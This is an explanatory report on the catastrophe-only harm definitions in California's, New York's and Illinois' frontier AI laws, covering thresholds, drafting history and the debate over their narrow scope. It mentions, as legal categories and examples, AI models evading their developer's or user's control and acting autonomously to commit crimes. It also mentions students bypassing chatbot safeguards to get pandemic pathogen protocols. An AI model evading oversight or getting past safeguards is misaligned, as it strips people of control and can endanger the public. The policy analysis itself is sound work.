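# Catastrophe-only harm thresholds in frontier AI laws, and the arguments over them

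## Frontier AI laws and the three limits on what they cover

Frontier AI laws impose safety and disclosure duties on companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed such laws, and the texts share most of their wording. Nearly all of the duties concern a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of property damage. These duties do not cover a hiring tool that rejects older applicants or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to one patient at a time. Supporters and critics disagree about whether this narrow scope is a strength.

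### What makes a model a frontier model

The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are foundation models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California statute, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model legally becomes a frontier model once its developer has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it.

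An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters, called weights, to improve its outputs, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. The legal threshold of 10^26 operations is a one followed by 26 zeros; a machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to complete them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that training used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold, and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which follow the original training run, also count toward the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

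Legislators care about what a model can do, but capability is hard to write into a statute and nobody knows it for certain until training is over. Computing power is a rough stand-in because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmark tests, and a developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology reviews the thresholds each year and must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law covers it, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

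Training computation is an imperfect proxy for danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the computation threshold. Yet US government testers had found those models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better algorithms could also let developers build more dangerous models with less computation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that the law's incentives will lead companies to train models with just under 10^26 operations or arrange their corporate structure to stay below the revenue threshold.

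That revenue threshold is $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, so a small subsidiary of a high-revenue company can still exceed it. A company that exceeds it and trains frontier models is a large frontier developer, and most of the duties apply only to these developers. The California legislature said it set the threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. An earlier draft set it at $100 million, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the increase among several changes made in response to the bill's opponents. In the act's findings, the legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass further legislation.

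### How many companies and models are over the lines

No official count of covered companies exists for 2026, because California keeps no register of them and the registers in New York and Illinois do not open until January 2027.

The best substitute is a projection from Epoch AI. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated trends in investment and hardware to estimate that there would be about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, the estimates range from about 10 models in the cautious scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one. The projection counts training runs, so several released versions of one base model count as one, and it leaves out models that companies never announce.

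Outsiders could observe much less. Epoch AI's model-by-model list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 operations but only two with estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and its plausible range, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, falls on both sides of the legal threshold. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch often infers computing power from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known figures. Outsiders are still some way from being able to verify whether a model crosses the threshold, as California wanted.

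The laws cover fewer companies than models. Brookings says SB 53 covers "only a handful of actors." In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins named OpenAI and xAI as having models over the threshold and expected other major labs to follow soon. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that the Illinois law covers. Epoch AI's search for very large models was most thorough for seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Adding Anthropic makes eight candidates, though some may not have crossed 10^26. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is a few dozen models from around ten companies. Firmer numbers should be available in 2027, because regulators in New York and Illinois must publish the names of the large frontier developers that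 register.

### Companies, models and harms

A frontier AI law therefore has three limits: a revenue threshold for companies, a computing threshold for models, and a definition of catastrophic risk for harms. A case can fall within some of these limits and outside others. Suppose employers rank job applicants with a model that a large frontier developer trained using 10^27 operations, and the model marks down women. The law covers the company and the model, but it doesn't require the developer to assess or disclose that harm. Now suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a smaller model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Legislators had this kind of harm in mind, but the law doesn't cover the company.

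People who call these laws narrow may mean any of the three limits, and each has a different remedy. Lowering the computing threshold would cover more developers, perhaps including DeepSeek, but helping the applicants in the first example would require a different definition of harm.

The limits also differ in how easily they can change. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but under the final law only the legislature can make changes. In New York and Illinois, the regulators' yearly reports, due from 2028 and 2029 respectively, may recommend changes to any part of the law. The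 rest of this report is about the limit on harms.

### From SB 1047 to Illinois

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 drew on that report. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Wiley Rein's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026, signed a rewritten version that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois came third, when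 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported the signing that day. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with some duties starting a year later.

New York's amendments brought its act close to California's. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The version the legislature first passed, preserved in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set the harm threshold at 100 people and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or cheaper ones distilled from them. It also allowed fines of $10 million and then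 $30 million, and forbade the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced or removed all of these provisions, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gives the 100-person and $100 million tests as current New York law.

### The duties that depend on the harm definition

None of the three laws requires a state agency to approve a model before release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. The paper says that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose what they find, and gives government bodies the means to check.

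A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is the central document under these laws. In it, the company must explain, among other things, how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The statutes don't prescribe the tests or the acceptable level of risk. They define a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so it doesn't have to mention discrimination or consumer fraud.

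Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include some information unrelated to catastrophe: the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

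All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The harm definition limits these rules too. A company that exaggerated its protections against bioweapons misuse could be in breach, but exaggerating how fairly its model treats loan applicants could only violate some other law.

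Illinois also requires audits, the first such mandate in the country. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the company can forbid copying or require that the review happen on its premises. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. California's bill included an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, but it was removed before passage.

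In the Illinois audit, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially met its framework and disclosure duties, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The audit does not determine whether the model is safe, and because the framework deals with catastrophic risk, the auditor has no duty to look at other harms. Auditors may be hard to find at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects a small pool, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits.

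The main differences between the three laws are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
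| Penalty for failing to register | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

Only the state attorney general can sue for the million-dollar penalties, and only against a large frontier developer. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't face these penalties if it fails to. The penalties are small even for large developers, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

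A developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation. This makes its published promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague. New York's final text (New York State Senate, 2026) slightly discourages this vagueness by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one.

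## How the statutes define catastrophe

California wrote the definition of catastrophic risk that New York and Illinois now also use. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to the other two.

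A risk is catastrophic only if it meets every condition in the definition. A frontier developer's work with a frontier model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing materially to a harm that exceeds the 50-person or billion-dollar threshold and arises from a single incident. During that incident, the model must be doing one of three listed things, and no exclusion may apply.

### The risk and the model's part in it

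The duties are triggered by risk, so they can apply before anyone is hurt. A developer that discovers in testing that its model could help someone kill thousands of people has found a catastrophic risk, even if it never releases the model.

The statutes don't define "foreseeable" or "material", or set a minimum probability for a risk to count. In other areas of law, a foreseeable harm is roughly one that a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated, and a material fact is one significant enough to affect a decision. In practice, the developer first judges which risks qualify in its own frontier AI framework, so a company that sets its capability thresholds high will find fewer catastrophic risks.

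The condition covers a broad range of developer activities. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Storage would cover model weights stolen from the company's servers, and use would cover the company's internal work. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

The developer's work need only "materially contribute" to the harm. A model's help to a terrorist can be a material contribution even if the terrorist still needs a laboratory, money and a way to spread the weapon. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill SB 1047, instead used the phrase "caused or materially enabled". This test is arguably stricter, because help can contribute to an attack without making it possible.

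California repeats the definition in the whistleblower provisions of its Labor Code, but with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". An employee's warning can therefore be about a smaller model, as long as a frontier developer is responsible for it.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The dead and the seriously injured appear to count together toward the threshold of "more than 50", so an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 41 would be enough. Short descriptions of the law often omit this detail. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, mentions only "more than 50 deaths" in its opening summary. The statutes don't define "serious injury", and it isn't clear whether severe psychological harm would qualify.

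The definition sets separate thresholds for harm to people and for financial damage. Meeting either is enough, but the two can't be added together. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", which covers data and patents as well as buildings. Lost equity value does not count, so if a model spread a false rumor that cut a bank's market value by $5 billion, the property damage would be zero. Lost wages, medical bills and lost sales are also hard to describe as damage to property. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 included the phrase "damage to rights in money or property", which might have covered more of these losses.

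SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation, so the threshold will gradually fall in real terms. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $740 million in today's money. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year.

All of the deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident, so separate small harms don't add up to a catastrophe.

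### The three kinds of listed conduct

The definition also restricts what the model must be doing when the harm occurs.

One kind of qualifying conduct is giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, even if a human is in charge throughout. Conventional weapons are not on the list. If a model taught someone to build a truck bomb that killed 60 people, the death toll would be high enough, but the conduct would not qualify unless a court read "chemical weapon" broadly enough to cover ordinary explosives.

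Another kind is a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretense, that the model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This condition excludes cases in which a hacker directs the model step by step, however much damage the attacks cause. A theft probably qualifies if an agent receives one instruction to steal from a bank's customers and then works alone for a week. The law is unclear on cases between these because the statutes don't explain what makes oversight meaningful.

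A model can't be convicted of a crime, so the test is whether the conduct would have been a crime if a human had committed it. But murder and theft depend partly on a person's state of mind, and courts have no settled way of finding the equivalent in software. Suppose a model that runs a chemical plant opens the wrong valve by accident and the gas kills 60 workers. A person who did that through carelessness would not normally be guilty of murder, so the definition probably doesn't cover the accident. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover it, because it applied to any Penal Code crime that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

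The third kind is a model evading the control of its developer or user. It may be the broadest of the three, because it requires neither a weapon nor a crime and the statutes don't define "evading". The California legislature's findings list loss of control, along with hacking and biological attacks, as a danger that can come from malfunction as well as malicious use.

The Assembly committee justified this list using the concept of marginal risk, which it took from the expert report that Newsom had commissioned. Marginal risk is the danger a new technology adds to that already posed by older ones, such as search engines. The committee argued that each kind of listed conduct once required expert knowledge. A search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making a pathogen. A large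 cyberattack used to require a skilled computer scientist, but a frontier model can find the weaknesses and write the malicious code itself.

This reasoning fits weapons and hacking better than theft or assault, which have never required much expertise. For those crimes, the committee relied on models' ability to act with little or no human prompting. In its analysis, the committee also described a much longer list of AI risks, including bias, financial scams, privacy violations and job losses, and acknowledged that some had already had real effects. It didn't explain why those risks would fail a test of marginal risk.

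### What the definition excludes

Apart from the rule on share values, there are three exclusions.

The most important exclusion in SB 53 is for risks from information that the public could already find, in much the same form, somewhere other than in a foundation model's output. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. SB 1047 was looser on this point. It excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from any source other than a model covered by the bill, so a smaller chatbot outside the bill could have counted. But SB 1047 was stricter on developers in requiring that an ordinary person could reasonably get the information. SB 53 has no such requirement, so a paper in an obscure technical journal might be enough.

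The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces used a frontier model in a lawful military strike, the deaths would not make the model a catastrophic risk under state law. Under a separate clause, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

The last exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It would apply, for example, if a frontier model only translated the menus in a criminal's software package. This exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models are built into other companies' products.

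### A pathogen and a hiring model

If a frontier model guided a novice through making and releasing a dangerous pathogen, the developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The Assembly committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to see whether people without special training could get this kind of help. Within an hour, the students had bypassed the safeguards and obtained a list of four potential pandemic pathogens, with detailed protocols. The committee's earlier analysis for a July hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), quotes OpenAI's April 2025 warning that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

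The remaining conditions are mostly easy to meet. The model's help is material if the novice could not have managed without it. A contagious pathogen could kill far more than 50 people, and one release would count as a single incident. The conduct condition is met because the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Neither the federal exclusion nor the one for other software applies.

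The remaining issue is the exclusion for public information, which is the developer's best argument. The risk would not count if the model had only repeated a published paper. But if it worked out why the novice's experiment kept failing and suggested a fix, the developer would have trouble finding the same advice in a similar form elsewhere. The case therefore meets the definition as long as the model does more than repeat what is already public.

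Suppose employers use a frontier model to rank job applicants, and the model rejects qualified applicants because they are Black. The risk could be foreseeable and material, since the developer might see the pattern in its own tests. The model also contributes materially to the harm because it produces the rankings.

The requirements for the size and type of harm are harder to meet. A rejected job application doesn't kill anyone, and it isn't a serious injury in the ordinary sense. The financial loss could be large: if 25,000 applicants each lost $50,000 in pay, the total would be $1.25 billion. But wages from a job a person never had are not obviously property. If a court counted them anyway and treated all the rejections as a single incident, no exclusion would apply.

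The case would still fail, because the model does none of the listed things. It doesn't help with a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Racial discrimination in hiring is unlawful, but it is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. The model also isn't evading anyone's control, since it ranks applicants as the employer asked.

A lawyer might also argue that a model evaded its user's control if the employer had told it to ignore race, but it guessed race from names and used it anyway. A court would probably reject this argument, because "evading control" suggests getting around the people supervising the model rather than doing an assigned task badly.

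Even if legislators cut the threshold to one person and one dollar, the law would still not cover the hiring model. To include it, they would have to add discrimination to the listed conduct and also count a kind of harm other than death, injury and property damage. A lower threshold would bring in smaller cases of the conduct already listed, such as a chemical attack on a single household or an unsupervised agent that steals one family's savings.

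### How the definition changed from 2024 to 2026

The current wording came out of two years of bargaining in California and New York. The table compares the main versions.

| Version | People killed or seriously injured | Money | Single incident required? | Conduct covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation | No | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity |
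| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention; evading control |
| SB 53, September 2025, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, excluding share value | Yes | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; evading control |
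| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | Weapons of mass destruction; crimes with no meaningful human intervention |
| RAISE Act as finally enacted, March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, excluding share value | Yes | Same as SB 53 as enacted |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Same as SB 53 as enacted |

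SB 1047 began with a slightly different structure. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2024 draft, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes a test based on "hazardous capability". A model had this capability if someone could use it to cause one of several severe harms that would be significantly harder to cause without it. Weapons had to cause mass casualties, while cyberattacks and autonomous crimes had to do at least $500 million of damage.

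The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, called the $500 million threshold "remarkably high" and argued that developers would find it extremely hard to assess in early testing. A developer can test whether a model can break into a power grid's control system, but it is much harder to know whether the resulting blackout would cost $400 million or $600 million. The institute wanted the legislature to drop the figure for cyberattacks and crimes, and to count property damage from weapons too. By August, cyberattacks and crimes could meet the threshold through either mass casualties or $500 million in damage. SB 53 then doubled the figure to $1 billion.

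The final SB 1047 also had a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security that were as severe as the listed ones. This clause might have covered the truck bomb, which SB 53 does not, but it would also have left developers less sure which risks they had to look for. Discrimination would have been hard to fit even under the catch-all, because the harm had to be to "public safety and security". The focus on physical and financial catastrophe therefore predates the compromises of 2025.

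The July draft of SB 53 removed the catch-all and replaced "mass casualties" with a number. It added evading control as a separate kind of dangerous behavior. It also covered cyberattacks on any target, whereas SB 1047 had required an attack on critical infrastructure.

In September the legislature cut the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, which broadened the definition, but most of its other edits narrowed it. The July draft had covered a model that assisted in a cyberattack, while the enacted text requires the model to carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. This may be the most important of the changes, because a human hacker using a model as a tool is an obvious way for a serious attack to happen. The legislature also replaced "a serious or violent felony" with murder and assault, which removed crimes such as arson. It deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct",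 leaving only a single incident, and added exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and share values. The Assembly committee lists these exclusions among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents, but does not list the lower casualty threshold.

New York also revised its definition before the final act. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes how the legislature first defined critical harm. That definition covered harm caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention. In the second case, the conduct had to amount to a crime under New York law that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The final act lowered the number of people who must be harmed, explicitly added cyberattacks and evading control, cut the long list of possible crimes to California's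 four, and introduced the single-incident test. A model whose careless conduct killed 120 people could have met the original definition, but it probably would not meet the final one unless it had also evaded control.

The Illinois General Assembly copied the definition in the California and New York laws with no real changes, including the conditions, the listed conduct, and the exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and other software. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as modeled in significant part on those two laws.

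### Why 50 people and $1 billion?

No public record appears to explain why legislators chose either number. SB 53's findings explain why the state should regulate catastrophic risk but not where catastrophic risk should begin. In July 2025 the Assembly committee wrote that the "high threshold creates a regime in which only the most dire situations are captured". That explains why the number is high, but it would support 200 people as well as 100. In September the committee used the new figure of 50 without explaining the change. The Senate committee's analysis of SB 1047 calls the required level of harm "substantial" without explaining how the drafters chose $500 million.

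The drafting history suggests that no formula connects the two thresholds. In July they were 100 people and $1 billion, or $10 million per person. In September the legislature cut the number of people to 50 but kept the $1 billion, which doubled the ratio to $20 million per person. If legislators had calculated the thresholds together, they would presumably have changed both. The figures are probably round numbers that the negotiating parties could accept, though nobody involved seems to have confirmed this publicly.

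The missing explanation matters less for some risks than for others. A developer worried about a pandemic pathogen does not need to distinguish between 50 deaths and 100, because the plausible outcomes run into the thousands or millions and no forecast is precise enough to separate the two figures. The choice of threshold matters more for unsupervised crime and accidents, where a death toll between 50 and 100 is easier to imagine. It also matters after a disaster, when investigators can count the victims and the developer must decide whether it has a duty to report.

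### Other legal duties and local rules

The definition determines what the frontier laws cover, but harms outside it can still be illegal under other laws. Under SB 53, a developer's duties are "cumulative" with its duties under other laws, and the act doesn't relieve anyone of those duties or limit existing rights and remedies. New York's final act has nearly identical wording, as did SB 1047.

The applicants whom the hiring model rejected can therefore still bring a claim under employment discrimination law, and the developer can't use its compliance with SB 53 as a defense. But the clause gives them no new rights, so any gap in existing law remains. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act rules out private lawsuits for violations of the act itself, so a victim in New York needs a right to sue under some other law. The text also leaves a large developer free to argue that someone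 else was responsible for the harm.

California's act displaces rules from cities, counties and other local bodies only if the rules were adopted on or after January 1, 2025, and specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Assembly committee's summary, "Preemption of local regulation of frontier models", makes the clause sound broader than it is.

SB 53 displaces local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a narrow definition of catastrophe leaves cities more room to regulate other harms. If San Francisco passed an ordinance in 2026 requiring frontier developers to give the city their test results on biological weapons, SB 53 would displace it. SB 53 would not affect an ordinance requiring employers to check their hiring software for racial bias, even if the software ran on a frontier model, because discrimination is not a catastrophic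 risk under the act. If the legislature added discrimination to the definition without rewriting the clause on local rules, the act would also displace local rules on how frontier developers manage discrimination.

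## The case for covering only catastrophic harm

Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, had to explain early on why his bills left out discrimination. In August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California wrote in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. The following week, eight of California's members of Congress urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill on similar grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024).

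Wiener answered Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that the bill addressed "severe and very tangible risks", such as models that help create new pathogens or carry out cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system, and he denied that it was about existential risk. Some of his allies supported the same narrow text with extinction in mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its bill analysis *SB 1047* (2024), praised the bill as a framework for oversight, given that a loss of control could end in human extinction.

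### Disasters that damages cannot repair

A lawsuit can compensate victims, and the threat of one can make a company more careful. Both effects weaken when the harm is very large, because money cannot bring back people who have died and a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

A company can lose no more than its assets, so liability alone may give it too little reason to prevent harm that would exceed them. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss to society is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $20 million. The company would therefore have no financial reason to spend $50 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the public would benefit far more than that. This is a reason to require precautions in advance.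 It applies much less to a claim by one rejected job applicant, which a large company can easily pay.

The Assembly committee's 2024 analysis quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that governments will almost certainly regulate too late if they wait for concrete harm.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports this argument with two historical examples. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying program that compromised 5 to 10 percent of all machines on the internet within a day. A court convicted him and sentenced him to probation, a fine and community service, but the security flaws remained. The report describes litigation as "an inherently reactive and piecemeal process". In the second example, tobacco, researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, but the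 main legal settlement came in 1998, after decades of deaths. The tobacco companies' payments over the next 25 years totaled an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion.

The tobacco case is good evidence that courts act too late, but poor evidence for covering only catastrophes. Cigarettes killed people one at a time, so a single-incident test like SB 53's would have excluded them. The report's third main example, the oil companies that played down climate change, also concerns harm that built up slowly. These cases show that lawsuits are a weak remedy for irreversible harm, whether sudden or gradual.

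### One bill for each problem

Wiener answered Lofgren on discrimination mainly by describing how the California legislature works. He wrote that Congress often passes many proposals on one subject as a package, while California legislators consider them one at a time and rarely expect a single bill to solve a whole problem. He listed nine other AI bills from the same session, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and watermarks. One of them, AB 2930, would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to carry out impact assessments. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the Assembly committee that analyzed both SB 1047 and SB 53.

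Supporters can also argue that if legislators can pass only a few AI laws, they should start where there is no law. Discrimination and consumer fraud were already illegal, but no California statute required a developer to find out whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops, in a statement collected in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The California Report says that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection.

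Murder and hacking were already crimes, and victims could sue for negligence, but California imposed no duty to look for catastrophic dangers beforehand. AB 2930 would have created a similar duty for automated decisions, but it failed. AB 3211, another bill on Wiener's list, also failed. It would have required companies to label AI-generated content, as KQED reported in *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Wiener's division of labor is a fair defense of a narrow bill only if the other bills also pass or existing law already covers the harms they address. A later section examines whether existing law does so.

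### What only the developer can see

A model's ability to help with a weapon exists before any customer uses it, so the developer can test for it before release, with safeguards switched off and full access to the model. Outsiders usually get only the finished product, and they get it later, so if checking is needed, the developer has to do it.

Bias in hiring is different because it depends partly on the employer's instructions, the applicants and how much weight managers give the ranking. An employer may be better placed than the developer to notice it. This is probably the best reason for a law about developers to treat the two kinds of harm differently.

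The California Report supports the premise about information, stating that frontier companies know the most about their models' capabilities and risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added in 2025 that the most serious risks may appear well before release, which is why SB 53 requires summaries of risks from internal use.

But the report's figures also show that companies withhold information about more than catastrophic risk. It cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average was 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for the steps taken to reduce them, and 15 percent for what happens once people use the models, which is where discrimination and consumer harm would appear. Developers can also run some bias tests themselves. Their private knowledge is a reason to require disclosure,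 but it doesn't by itself justify limiting the requirement to catastrophic risk.

### Small firms, certainty and votes

Wiener told Lofgren that SB 1047 would not apply to start-ups, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that Ari Kagan, a consultant who worked with Wiener on the bill, said at a town hall that companies would have to assess only the most catastrophic capabilities, such as creating biological weapons. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies.

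The computing and revenue thresholds exempt small firms, so a legislature could broaden the definition of harm and require the same five to eight companies to test for discrimination without covering any start-ups. But the choice of harms still affects which companies a law should cover. Supporters expect catastrophic abilities to appear first in the largest models, so a law about catastrophe can reasonably begin with the companies that train them. A small, cheap model can reject job applicants just as unfairly as a large one, so a discrimination law limited to frontier developers would miss much of the problem, and an adequate one would have to cover many more companies.

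Covering only catastrophic harm also gives companies more certainty about what they must do. A company can plan tests for pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control, but under an open-ended duty to prevent harm it has no obvious way to tell when it has done enough. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047's "vague and impractical" requirements would create uncertainty and high costs. When SB 53 passed, the head of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, praised it for giving companies clarity.

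Even a short list of harms is hard to define precisely. SB 1047's original test was whether a harm would be much harder to cause without the model. The Assembly committee pointed out that this test might not cover stabbings by an autonomous robot, since the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced the test with an exemption for public information, but admitted that the new wording was also imperfect. SB 53 is similarly unclear because it doesn't define terms such as "material" and "meaningful".

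Finally, a narrow bill may pass where a broader one can't. In *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, called SB 53 that bill's "weaker sequel". It thought Newsom was more likely to sign SB 53 because the bill required only transparency and followed his own working group's advice.

Wiener gave a similar account on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said that SB 1047 was a liability law and "that didn't fly", so SB 53 became a transparency law. He also said that polls had shown nearly 80 percent support for SB 1047, although Kevin Frazier, one of the hosts, doubted that such polls mean much. An early version of SB 1047 had passed the state senate 32 to 1, but the governor vetoed the final bill.

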